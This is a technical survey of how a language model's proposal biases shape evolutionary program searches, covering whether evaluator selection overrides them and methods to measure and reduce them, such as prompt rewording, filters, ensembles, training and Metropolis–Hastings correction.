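Classical operators work on the form of a program. If the names S and R were swapped everywhere, subtree mutation with equal probabilities would make the same proposals with the names swapped. A language model's proposals would probably change, because it uses names as evidence of what a variable means. Yao and colleagues saw this in symbolic regression, where hiding the variable names and the subject made the model's suggestions worse. Classical operators do produce a surplus of simple behaviors, which is a bias in meaning, but it arises because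 more programs have those behaviors, not because the operators represent what programs do.

A classical bias is also easier to write down than a language model's proposal distribution, which has no comparably short description. Whigham (1996) argues in his doctoral thesis that a grammar separates language bias from the learning system, and his program has operators that let the user define search bias explicitly. But even a bias with a short description can have consequences that aren't obvious. Subtree crossover can be defined in a sentence, yet its limiting size distribution in general trees still lacked a proof in 2006, and bloat surprised the people who had written the operators.

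The largest difference may be that a language model's proposals correlate with human purposes. In the comparison by Brownlee and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo's edits passed a project's tests more than six times as often as random statement edits. The model learned from code that people wrote, mostly to do something useful. Classical systems get some knowledge of what is useful from the user, who picks functions that suit the problem. Dick and Whigham designed one grammar after inspecting solutions that evolved with earlier grammars. But once the user has made these choices, the operator is as likely to propose R ÷ R as R × R.

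Finally, subtree mutation takes no instruction, so rewording the task can't affect it. With a language model as the mutator, paraphrasing a single mutation command with ChatGPT was enough to change how widely the chains explored. The nearest classical equivalent is changing how the grammar is written. Two grammars for the same language can lead to different searches, and Dick and Whigham warn that even small changes in grammar design make results from different papers hard to compare. But a grammar is a short file, and someone can work out how a change to it affects the proposal probabilities.

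Classical genetic programming is also biased, but the evidence indicates that its operators' biases are simpler to state than a language model's and mostly unrelated to what a program is for. Both kinds of bias can remain when a user replaces the evaluator. The classical kind mainly hinders goals that require complex behavior or an awkward program shape, whatever their purpose. A language model's bias can help one human goal and hinder another of similar complexity because programmers have written far more code for the first.

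## Does selection by the evaluator override the bias?

The neutral chains had no selection to counter the mutator's bias. In a real search, a program that scores badly will die out even if the model writes it readily. In complete runs, this selection only partly overrides the bias. If it overrode the bias completely, searches with the same evaluator would return much the same kind of program whichever model wrote the candidates. If it had no effect, a long search would do no better than a few samples from the model.

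### Different models under the same evaluator

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary search with 15 models on eight tasks, two each in route planning, prompt writing, equation discovery and bin packing. Each run lasted 30 generations, and only the best fifth of the population could become parents. On each task, all models had the same evaluator, selection rule and initial population.

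On bin packing, the models' normalized scores were all between 31.7 and 33.2 after the first generation. After 30 generations, GPT-3.5 Turbo had reached 41.0 and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had reached 92.0. The Mistral model also had the highest final score averaged over all tasks, although six other models had done better when asked for a solution directly.

There were only two runs per model and task, so luck accounts for some of the spread. A bigger problem is that the scores measure ability, so GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Mistral model may favor the same kinds of program and differ only in how well they improve them. The experiment shows that the mutator affects how far a search gets, but not that a model biases the search toward a particular kind of program.

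Zhang and colleagues explain the differences by how often a model's valid candidates beat the parents in the prompt. In their regression, a model's direct ability and the size of its changes together explained 20% of the variance in final scores, and adding this rate of improvement raised that to 37%. The explanation is partly circular, since a run that improves more often will usually end higher. So they also replaced some of one model's proposals with those of a second model that had similar direct ability but improved on its parents less often. On bin packing and a 60-city route, the results got steadily worse as the second model's share grew. The effect on prompt writing was weaker, and they acknowledge that swapping models changes more than the rate of improvement.

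Novelty, measured as a candidate's distance from everything the run had already produced, didn't predict the final score. Novel candidates raised the chance of a new best score only when the population was already concentrated in one region. A mutator that makes small, familiar changes can therefore do well if those changes lead toward the goal.

van Stein, Kononova and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, looked at the form of the programs as well as their scores. They studied LLaMEA, a system in which a language model writes whole optimization algorithms, by default with one parent and one child at a time. They computed 26 features of each program, such as its length and depth of nesting, and plotted the programs in two dimensions. Under the same evaluator, programs by different models occupied different regions of the plot. This is more direct evidence of a bias that survives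 selection, because the models left recognizable marks on the code.

Separate runs with the same model also formed separate clusters, so no model led all its runs to the same form. But each child is a modified copy of its parent, so a run's programs would cluster together anyway. The plotting method, t-SNE, preserves close neighbors better than distances between groups, so we can't tell from the plot how different the clusters are.

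The evolved programs tended to grow longer, especially with GPT-4o. More complex programs scored better on bin packing and general numerical optimization, so selection may explain the growth there. On route planning, code also grew during the search although simpler programs tended to score better, so the evaluator was apparently not rewarding the extra complexity. This growth could come from the model's tendency to write longer code, or it could be bloat, as in classical genetic programming, which arises only under selection. Running the same prompts without selection would help separate the two explanations.

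### What changes during a run

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded the programs, prompts and scores of 121 runs of 100 iterations each. The runs used four frameworks (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX) and five models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google. The 16 tasks were six mathematical problems in Python and ten programming-contest problems in C++.

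A language model sorted the edits into nine overlapping types. The most common was parameter tuning, which changes a number without changing the algorithm. Architectural changes, which replace a core part of the algorithm, were rarer but helped more often, with an odds ratio of 1.55 for a higher score. Edits that made the same computation more efficient had an odds ratio of 1.61. Adding or removing an external library had the highest odds ratio, 3.58, but there were only 104 such edits, and this was the only type for which the model's labels agreed poorly with a human's.

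This could be a bias toward cautious edits, which one would expect from a mutator that tends to keep a familiar structure. But tuning edits were useful too. They were 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among edits in general. The models may also have attempted architectural changes mainly when one looked promising, in which case forcing more of them wouldn't help as often.

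#### Code that comes back

In the median run, about 30% of the added lines matched lines that the same lineage had deleted, typically five iterations earlier. The paper's main text describes these lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to its appendix, the count also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing. In one run, the search repeatedly deleted and restored the same cooling rate, 0.99992.

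This resembles the neutral chains that alternated between two programs, except that here an evaluator was in place. It is probably the best evidence in these runs that the model keeps returning to the same forms. Still, restoring a line makes sense if deleting it lowered the score. The share of repeated lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs, but some rise is unavoidable because the number of deleted lines that a new line could match keeps growing. A comparison with random edits would show how much repetition to expect, but Pelleriti and colleagues didn't make one.

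The format of the edits also matters. When DeepSeek's reasoning model submitted patches on one contest problem, 20% of the changed code was lines that repeated a deleted line with different numbers. The share was 2% when the same model rewrote the whole program each time. A user could easily mistake this effect of the patch format for a bias in the model.

#### Replaying a prompt

Pelleriti and colleagues tested whether successes were accidents by taking 36 programs from the runs and sending the prompt behind each one to a model ten more times. In the median case, no replay reproduced the original program, but the replays reached 0.76 of its score. They conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible even though the specific programs aren't. If so, the model and the prompt together lead to a family of similarly good programs, and chance partly determines which one the search finds.

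The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because it measures how much of the original score the replays recovered, not how much of the improvement. If a parent scored 0.90 and its child scored 1.00, a replay that returned the parent unchanged would recover 90% of the child's score and none of the improvement. In one of the paper's examples, the replays reached 0.96 of the original score, and the paper describes the pattern as a return to the parent. Comparing the texts also can't show whether the ten replays used the same algorithm, which we would need to know to infer a bias.

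#### Tuning one program from the middle of a run

The last experiment measured how much of a run's progress comes from better numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs, kept their structure fixed, and tuned a median of six numbers in each with Bayesian optimization, a standard method that uses the results so far to choose the next settings to test. With 24 evaluations per program, tuning improved 22 of the 36. Of the 15 tuned programs they compared with the final best of the run, 13 matched or beat it. In one run on a geometry problem, the search finished at 0.521, but tuning one of its programs gave 0.886.

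On these mathematical tasks, later iterations seldom found a new structure that helped more than choosing good numbers for an old one. This is consistent with the model settling early on a structure it is biased toward, but also with language models being worse at choosing numbers than a method designed for it. Moreover, the programs from the middle of a run already contain whatever selection had achieved by then.

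#### How few edits separate the first program from the best

The final best program was a median of six edits away from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest tasks. Most of the other iterations went to branches that contributed nothing to it.

That leaves little time for small biases to build up. An unscored feature that the model removes in one rewrite out of ten has a 53% chance of surviving six rewrites, but almost no chance of surviving 50. In runs this short, the starting program probably determines much of the form that the evaluator doesn't score. The contest programs, for example, began large and ended at about the same length. Long neutral chains may therefore exaggerate how far a mutator's biases accumulate in a typical search, but the biases visible in a single proposal matter just as much in short runs.

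### How much does choosing the parents add?

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. One draws independent programs from the model and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors. Both methods use scores only to pick the final winner, not to decide what the model sees next.

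On nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and a second simple method did so on six. On ten contest problems with 50 programs each, both simple methods won on eight. The comparison on the mathematical problems is limited because ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem and divided its calls among three Gemini models, while the simple methods always used the most capable of the three.

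Even so, repeated selection seems to add little over independent sampling at these budgets. Independent sampling never changes the proposal distribution. It is a single round of best-of-N selection, so the bound on such a round applies in full. When an evolutionary search does no better, its evaluator is probably also mostly choosing among programs the model was likely to write anyway.

How people set up the search clearly affected the results. On the uncertainty inequality problem, all the methods improved the earlier bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. A stalled search is therefore not always evidence of a biased mutator, since the formulation may exclude better solutions. In a test on packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve found the best known result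 in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt and in one of three without them.

### Evolved programs in Core War

Core War is a programming game in which short assembly programs, called warriors, share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to evolve warriors. The game's language is rare in training data, so the model has learned little about writing it well. A warrior it wrote in one attempt beat an average of 1.7% of 294 human-written warriors, and eight attempts together beat 22.1%.

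Kumar and colleagues then ran a separate search of 1,000 iterations against each of 294 human warriors. The model's instructions were to improve the warrior, and the evaluator supplied the opponent, so each search gave the same mutator a new target. Together, the resulting champions beat 89.1% of the human warriors.

That figure overstates how well each search hit its own target. It counts a human warrior as beaten if any champion beat it, and 294 different programs would beat many opponents between them even if none had specialized. The searches also had far more attempts than the set of eight. The results for individual warriors are more informative. An evolved champion beat or tied 27.9% of the human warriors on average, compared with 1.7% for a single attempt. The 1.7% doesn't include ties, but selection still clearly took the model well beyond its first proposals.

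In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues changed the evaluator each round by evolving a new warrior against the champions of earlier rounds. They did 96 runs with different starting warriors. Over the rounds, champions from different runs became more alike in behavior, measured by their results against 317 human-written warriors. Their source code, compared by text embeddings, stayed about as varied.

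Here the pressure toward similar programs came from the evaluator, and it acted on behavior. If the model had been pulling all the runs toward one preferred way of writing a warrior, the code should have become more alike too, but its variation stayed constant. The model could still have given the warriors a common style in the first round, which constant variation wouldn't reveal. The convergence in behavior was also weak, and visible only in the statistics of many runs.

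### Results that nobody had found before

FunSearch set a record in combinatorics with a cap set in eight dimensions. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three points on a line. Nobody had found one that large in eight dimensions before, so selection led to a set that the model can't have recalled from its training data.

At FunSearch's rate of 4 successes in 140 runs, though, a user would need about 100 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the result once. Peran and colleagues point to path dependence, since the model's later proposals depend on its own earlier programs. The bias may even have helped, because FunSearch's developers linked it to the symmetry of the solutions. If large cap sets tend to be symmetric, the evaluator and the bias favored the same programs, so this success doesn't clearly show the evaluator overriding the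 bias.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's method, applied twice, needs 49. In searches like this one, the language model usually writes a program that looks for the answer numerically, rather than writing the answer itself. Even a conventional program can return a mathematical object unlike anything people have written down, so a bias toward familiar code doesn't have to produce familiar results. This doesn't apply when the user wants the program itself, as with a bin-packing rule, because the code is then the result.

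In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. They rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). The improvements are good evidence that such a search can go beyond known solutions. The rediscoveries are harder to interpret, because a model could have recalled a published construction. In some cases AlphaEvolve also generalized results for particular input values into a formula for all input values.

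Gideoni and colleagues mention that in this survey, a better formulation or a reference to a relevant theorem could decide whether AlphaEvolve improved a bound or made no progress. The cases with a theorem are especially relevant to the bias, because if a hint in the prompt gets a stalled search to improve while the evaluator stays the same, the evaluator could already have scored the better solution higher, but the model wasn't proposing it.

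It is hard to say how often such searches succeed. AlphaEvolve runs on Google's infrastructure, and Peran and colleagues note that outsiders can't repeat its production results. They suggest that papers on open systems report the distribution of results over all runs instead of the best result.

### When selection wins

Selection can overcome the mutator's preferences if a better design appears within the budget, or if it can be reached through small changes, each of which raises the score. In both cases, the evaluator must also reliably distinguish the better design from more familiar ones.

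A design that has to appear in one step needs a probability of about 3% per proposal to have a 95% chance of turning up among 100 proposals, the length of a run in the study by Pelleriti and colleagues. With a million proposals, as in FunSearch, three in a million is enough. The same model can therefore look heavily biased in a short run and much less so in a long one. On one problem in the study by Gideoni and colleagues, finding how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593, while their simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, so the result suggests that the simple methods would not hold up at much larger budgets, as Gideoni and colleagues expect them to. But AlphaEvolve also had more expert knowledge to start from, so the budget may not explain the whole gap.

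In Zhang and colleagues' work, the successful runs made frequent small improvements instead of rare large ones, which supports the value of small scored steps. Many algorithms don't offer such steps. A half-finished majority-vote program, for instance, doesn't earn half the score. A model that never proposes using a candidate and a counter gets no partial credit, and it will keep refining the method it already produces.

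How much the score gap matters depends on how noisy the scores are. Gideoni and colleagues studied searches for *scaffolds*, programs that organize calls to a language model, for example by asking a question several times and taking the majority answer. Each search scored its candidates with three evaluations on the 2024 AIME competition, and the winners did more than 10 percentage points worse on the 2025 competition. Hand-designed majority voting lost only about 5 points, so the 2025 questions were probably harder, but that explains only part of the winners' drop.

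Luck can explain much of the rest. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy to half a point would take more than 60 evaluations per question. With three evaluations, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would then appear about 5 points better than it is. A search that selects on such differences is in effect picking at random from the mutator's proposals, so the result reflects the mutator's preferences almost unchanged.

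Even when a score gap is clear and repeatable, selection can favor the wrong program. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 of the contest runs on the hidden tests that decide the real contests. By their counts, nine runs improved on both the public and the hidden tests, and nine improved on the public tests but got worse on the hidden ones. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. In the nine runs that got worse on the hidden tests, selection changed what the search returned, but it fitted the program to the public tests at the expense of the user's goal.

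## Can the bias be measured and reduced?

A user whose search keeps returning familiar programs can reword the prompt, filter out repeats, add other mutators, or train the model during the search. These methods change the proposal distribution but don't make it neutral, because each introduces a new bias. There is an exact statistical correction for a biased mutator, but it is impractical for language models.

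### Rewording the prompt

The easiest countermeasure is to remove the words that prompt a familiar answer. *Widening the Mathematical Search Space with Abstraction‑Encouraging Prompts*, a 2025 workshop study, tested this on activation functions, which turn one number into another inside a neural network. The study compared four styles of prompt, from explicit to fully abstract, on three models and collected 12,000 functions. It reports that models often repeat familiar patterns, especially when the prompt names a role ("activation function") or a framework (such as PyTorch, a neural-network library). Seemingly minor differences in wording significantly changed which operators and mathematical properties appeared.

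The study measured the variety of the functions, but variety alone doesn't make a function useful. An abstract prompt also withholds information that can help, as Yao and colleagues saw in symbolic regression. Even with an abstract prompt, the model probably defaults to whatever it treats as a typical function when it knows nothing about the purpose.

A prompt can instead list what to avoid. *Towards Automated Machine Learning Research* (2024) asked a model for an activation function that explores unusual operations and doesn't resemble the common functions ReLU, ELU, Sigmoid or Tanh. In the paper's example, the model followed the instruction and didn't use existing functions directly. But the list omits other standard functions, such as GELU and Softplus, and the request for unusual operations favors functions that look strange whether or not they work better.

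Some users want to keep the bias. In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for activation functions and considered the model's bias toward meaningful functions an advantage.

### Filters and archives

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a system that checks for near-duplicates before it runs a new program. It converts the code into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and compares it with the embeddings of stored programs. If the highest similarity is above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. On a circle-packing problem, the search did much better with the embedding filter than without it, but adding the judge made little difference.

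A filter's effect on the proposals is easy to calculate. Let S be the set of programs it rejects, and q(S) their total probability. If the system keeps sampling until a program passes, every program outside S has the new probability

q′(y) = q(y) / (1 − q(S))

Blocking some programs makes all the remaining ones more likely by the same factor, so the ratios between them don't change. In the earlier two-design example, blocking every version of the conventional design A would raise the probability of the unusual design B only from 0.00001 to 0.0000102, because nearly all of the freed probability would go to other designs.

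The filter therefore penalizes repetition but doesn't change the relative probabilities of new programs. It helps most when repetition is severe. In most of the model's neutral chains, over 93% of the steps returned to an earlier skeleton. Rejecting those steps would make each new skeleton at least 14 times as likely per accepted proposal. Each rejected program would still require a model call, but the system wouldn't have to run it.

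The filter also favors designs whose embeddings differ. A version of design A with different names and layout may pass, although it adds nothing new.

An archive that keeps dissimilar programs acts after the model has proposed them. MAP-Elites, for example, sorts programs into niches by features such as length or running time and keeps the best program in each, so an unusual program only has to beat others in its own niche. This would protect design B once it had appeared, but wouldn't make the model write it. The user also has to choose the features, and programs that differ only in other ways will compete for the same niche.

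A large archive can preserve variety even without niches. In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) compared databases of 70, 1,000 and 10,000 programs. The smallest could improve faster over roughly the first 20,000 generated programs, because good programs became parents more often. After that it improved little, and the larger ones did better.

Even with these measures, ShinkaEvolve's changes on ten programming-contest problems stayed algorithmically close to the starting programs, and Lange and colleagues suspect that the search overfits to them. But the starting programs were already strong and the runs lasted only 50 generations, so small changes may have been sensible.

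Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery*, act on ideas instead of text. The language model lists the concepts in each program, and the system estimates how common each combination is among high-scoring and low-scoring programs. A program with concepts b becomes a parent with probability proportional to

w(b) = p(b | good) / p(b | bad)

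If a combination of concepts appears in 30% of the good programs and 10% of the bad ones, its weight is 3. On several combinatorics problems, choosing parents by weight found better solutions than choosing them by score. The gains came largely from learning which concepts to avoid, which is useful if the model keeps proposing a familiar idea that doesn't work. But the same model names the concepts, so a useful feature that it doesn't recognize gets no weight of its own.

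### Using several models

An ensemble draws each proposal from one of several models, so its proposal distribution is a weighted average of theirs. Suppose five models have equal weight, and four of them propose design B with probability 0.00001. If the fifth proposes it with probability 0.001, the average is 0.000208, and 1,000 draws from the ensemble have a 19% chance of including B, compared with 1% for 1,000 draws from one of the other four models. But if all five models have the same low probability, the ensemble is no more likely to produce B than any one of them.

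ShinkaEvolve adjusts each model's sampling weight during the run. It rewards a model when its program beats both the parent and the initial program, and the reward grows exponentially with the size of the improvement. This favors models that make bold changes, and it lets the evaluator influence the mutator without any training. In Lange and colleagues' comparison, a fixed ensemble did moderately better than GPT-5-nano alone, and the adaptive ensemble did best. They describe the adaptive ensemble's advantage over the fixed one as slight in one place and significant in another. Because GPT-5-nano is a small model, some of the gain over using it alone may come from adding stronger models rather than from variety.

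#### Do different models share preferences?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models open-ended questions and compared the embeddings of their answers. They give detailed results for 25 models on 100 questions. The average similarity between answers from different models was between 0.71 and 0.82, and some answers were identical. Jiang and colleagues warn that an ensemble may not provide real variety if its members had similar training.

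These figures need a baseline, because answers to the same question share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) estimated one from pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the original study's threshold for convergence. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither study collected human answers for comparison, so we don't know how much of this excess is specific to models.

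Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. To summarize such a distribution, they use the *effective number*, the exponential of the entropy:

N_eff = exp( −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ )

where sᵢ is the share of idea i. Three equally common ideas give 3, while shares of 90% and 10% give 1.4. The metaphors had an effective number of 6.2, but this fell to 1.9 among the answers that committed to a single metaphor. Most of the rarer ideas came from a few models that offered several metaphors at once. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

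The evidence therefore suggests that models share a favorite answer in some cases, and that a prompt can bring out less common alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of the embeddings. But all of these answers were ordinary text, and models may agree more or less when they write programs. The eight models that Twist and colleagues tested had the same three favorite libraries, whereas the programs from van Stein and colleagues' searches had features that distinguished the models that wrote them. An ensemble may therefore vary the style of the code more than the libraries it uses by default.

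### Adding random edits

A search can also mix model edits with classical ones. If a fraction ε of the edits are random, the proposal distribution becomes

q_mix(y | x) = (1 − ε) · q_model(y | x) + ε · q_random(y | x)

If a share ε of edits comes from the random operator, every program that operator can produce has a probability of at least ε · q_random, however rarely the model would propose it. For the bin-packing rule S − R × R, which subtree mutation writes with probability 1/96, a 10% share of random edits guarantees at least 1/960. But this guarantee is almost no help for an algorithm that needs dozens of coordinated changes. The random edits also add the classical biases toward certain program sizes and simple behaviors.

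In *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models*, Uzun, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) first used random edits to produce 1,129 working variants of an image-recognition network with different layer widths. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter code model on these variants and used it to continue the search. The best accuracy after one round of training on the images rose from 25.0% to 31.1%, and the model proposed unusual layer widths.

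The random edits had drawn widths from 4 to about 1,000, so the model may have learned unusual widths from them. If so, random edits can weaken a convention by changing the training data. The experiment can't confirm this, because it didn't compare the model with one that hadn't seen those variants. Only 20 of the model's 220 proposals were valid, so the later results also come from few networks.

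### Training the mutator during the search

Training can teach the model to propose what the evaluator rewards. In ThetaEvolve, one model writes programs, the evaluator scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. On a circle-packing problem with a best known score of about 2.636, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average of 2.35 after 200 steps with training, while the same model without training reached 2.10 after 600 steps. An 8-billion-parameter model reached about 2.636 with or without training, so there was little room for training to improve its score.

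ThetaEvolve's rewards also introduce a preference for new programs that fail over copies of good ones. A program identical to its parent gets −0.3, whereas one that runs but produces an invalid solution gets −0.1. ThetaEvolve penalizes programs that match any stored program when comments are ignored, too.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a model on a single problem. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average score, and they warn that it can settle on safe outputs and miss a rare breakthrough. Their method, TTT-Discover, instead weights each output by

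exp(βR) / E[exp(βR)]

where R is its score and E is the average over the model's outputs. This is also the factor by which tilting changes the output's probability, so training pushes the model toward its own tilted distribution. With an open 120-billion-parameter model, a run made 25,600 attempts and cost about $500. On one graphics chip, it produced a program that took 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry in a competition. TTT-Discover also applies a KL penalty for moving away from the initial model, so the original preferences lose influence but don't disappear.

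Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, train on failed programs too. Their method, SOAR, works on the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a program must infer a rule that turns one colored grid into another. A program that fails its puzzle is still a correct solution to a different one, whose answer is the grid it produced. SOAR relabels failures this way and fine-tunes the model on them. Search with the original models solved 14 to 26% of the test puzzles, and four rounds of training added 10 to 19 percentage points. The best result was 52%, with more training on the test puzzles but not their answers.

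SOAR trains the model only on programs the model wrote itself, so training could strengthen some of the model's habits. SOAR includes low-scoring programs for variety, and before the final stage it removes near-duplicates and favors shorter programs. The preference for short programs comes from this data selection, and it would remain if a user changed the evaluator but kept the trained model.

#### Learning how far to move

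In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2027) train a model to control the size of its mutations. The model rewrites descriptions of trading strategies in response to requests for a low, medium or high change. The size of a change is the fraction of time steps at which the parent and child programs give different trading signals. When the training prompts merely contained the labels "low", "medium" or "high", the correlation between the requested and actual size was 0.02. Training on measured changes raised it to 0.31, and a further stage that favored children closer to the requested size raised it to 0.82.

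At low strength, 86% of the edits changed only a parameter, compared with less than 1% at high strength. A user could therefore reduce a bias toward cautious edits by asking for larger ones. The trained model's edits caused a severe drop in score less often than random edits did (9% against 14%).

Siper and colleagues built the training data from trading programs with a good ratio of return to risk. They applied random edits that made these programs worse, then reversed the sequence so that the model saw improvements. The model therefore learned which edits lead toward profitable trading, as well as how large edits should be. If a user wanted to evolve strategies for another purpose, the mutator would still favor edits that lead toward profitable trading.

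#### What happens when the goal changes

The tilted distribution shows what a trained mutator carries over. Suppose training on an old score f₁, with a KL penalty of weight λ, has turned a model p₀ into one proportional to p₀ · exp(f₁/λ). If a user then selects for a new score f₂ with strength β, the result is

log p(y) = β f₂(y) + f₁(y)/λ + log p₀(y) + constant

The old evaluator has become part of the proposal distribution, so it still influences the search after the user has replaced it. To remove the f₁ term, the user has to go back to p₀ and train again on f₂. Changing the goal then means changing the model's weights as well as the evaluator. A script can automate this, but each new goal requires another training run.

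ThetaEvolve provides a partial exception. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on circle packing, then used it on other problems without further training. Its average results were better than the original model's, and often as good as those of a model trained on the new problem. It apparently learned something general about improving programs. But the new problems were also mathematical optimization tasks and may have needed similar numerical methods. A goal that conflicts with the old one would be a harder test.

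### The Metropolis–Hastings correction

Statisticians have a standard way to remove a proposal bias from a chain. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm starts with a chosen target distribution π, proposes a move from the current program x to a new program y, and accepts it with probability

a(x → y) = min( 1, [π(y) · q(x | y)] / [π(x) · q(y | x)] )

If the sampler rejects a move from program x to program y, the chain stays at x for another step. The ratio q(x | y) / q(y | x) compares how likely the mutator is to propose the reverse move and the forward move. A move that the mutator is likely to propose but unlikely to reverse gets a lower acceptance probability. To rank programs only by their score f, one sets the target distribution π(y) proportional to exp(βf(y)).

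Suppose the model turns a conventional program, C, into an unusual one, U, with probability 0.001, turns U into C with probability 0.2, and otherwise returns the program unchanged. If the two programs score the same, the algorithm always accepts a move from C to U, but accepts a move back only with probability 0.001/0.2 = 0.005. The chain then moves from U to C with probability 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001, the same as from C to U, so it spends half its time at each program.

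The next table gives the long-run share of time spent at U under three acceptance rules. The second rule uses only the scores and omits the ratio of proposal probabilities.

| Acceptance rule | Equal scores | U scores 0.1 higher, β = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every move | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Scores only | 0.5% | 43% |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 50% | 99.3% |

With scores only, the chain spends more time at C than at U, even though U is better. The correction removes this effect exactly, but reaching U from C still takes 1,000 proposals on average.

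The first practical obstacle is computing the reverse probability, q(x | y), which is the probability that the model would write the parent x if given the child y. This requires the model's probability for each token of the parent, which a commercial provider may not offer. The prompt in an evolutionary search may also contain several earlier programs, their scores and advice from earlier rounds, so it isn't obvious what the prompt for the reverse move should be.

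Reasoning makes the calculation much harder. A reasoning model first writes a hidden text z and then the program, so the probability of the program is a sum over all possible reasoning texts:

q(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' cost estimate, each attempt averages 16,000 generated tokens, and there are too many possible texts of that length to list. One could estimate the sum from a sample of reasoning texts, but most would lead to other programs and contribute almost nothing to it.

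Rejections are also expensive. At an acceptance probability of 0.005, a chain makes an average of 200 proposals for each accepted move. TTT-Discover's budget is about two cents per attempt, so each accepted move would cost about $4. The acceptance probability can be far lower for longer programs. If the log-probabilities of the forward and reverse moves differ by an average of 0.1 nats per token over 200 tokens, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(−20), or about one in 500 million.

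Even a perfect correction requires choosing a target distribution. If the target π is proportional to exp(βf), where f is the score, all programs with the same score are equally likely. Long programs vastly outnumber short ones, so this target would lead to something like bloat. A length penalty added to prevent this would also be a preference.

### How to test a particular system

None of these methods requires knowing in advance what the mutator favors, but knowing helps a user choose between them. The following test uses only the mutator, the evaluator and a few starting programs.

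1. **Run neutral chains.** Start from at least four programs that solve the task in different ways, including one in an unusual style. Use the search's own prompt with the scores removed, and accept every program that runs. Gurkan and colleagues used 300 steps. Run chains with a random operator too, since repetition is hard to interpret without a baseline.

2. **Record the attractors.** At the end of each chain, note the algorithm, data structures, libraries, length and number of comments. If chains from different starting programs end with the same features, the mutator probably favors them. The effective number of algorithms summarizes how concentrated the endpoints are.

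3. **Repeat with another prompt and another model.** Because wording and reasoning both affected the published chains, a single combination isn't enough. If a feature disappears when the prompt changes, rewording is the cheapest remedy. If it disappears only with a different model, an ensemble is more promising. With four starting programs, two prompts and two models, 300 steps each come to 4,800 proposals, or about $100 at two cents apiece.

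4. **Compare the attractors with evolved winners.** Run the full search several times under at least two evaluators, again from different starting programs. Suppose 90% of the neutral chains end with a certain data structure. If 90% of the winners have it under both evaluators, selection has probably not affected it. If only half the winners have it under one evaluator, selection has reduced the odds from 9 to 1 to even. With ten runs, the difference between nine and five could easily be chance, so this step needs more runs than the others.

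Attractors and winners can also share a feature because the evaluator rewards it. Researchers can check this by replacing the feature by hand in a winning program, leaving the rest unchanged, and scoring the program again. If the score drops, the evaluator rewards the feature. If the score stays the same, the feature probably came from the mutator or the starting program.

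## Does the bias count as a second objective, and does it make retargeting impure?

A mutator's bias meets the definition of an implicit objective because it influences what a search returns although no evaluator defines it. But that definition is broad enough to include a loaded die, which affects who wins a game, and few people would say that a loaded die has a goal.

If the bias is an objective, it should pass four tests. It should break ties between programs with equal scores, sometimes lead the search to accept a lower score, and persist when the user changes the evaluator. Later mutations should also restore a favored feature if someone edits it out of a program.

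### Which tests does the evidence meet?

Language models clearly break ties. Every valid program counts equally in a neutral chain, yet in most of the chains that Gurkan and colleagues ran, the model kept returning to a few skeletons. Breaking ties is an easy test to pass, though, because classical operators and loaded dice do it too.

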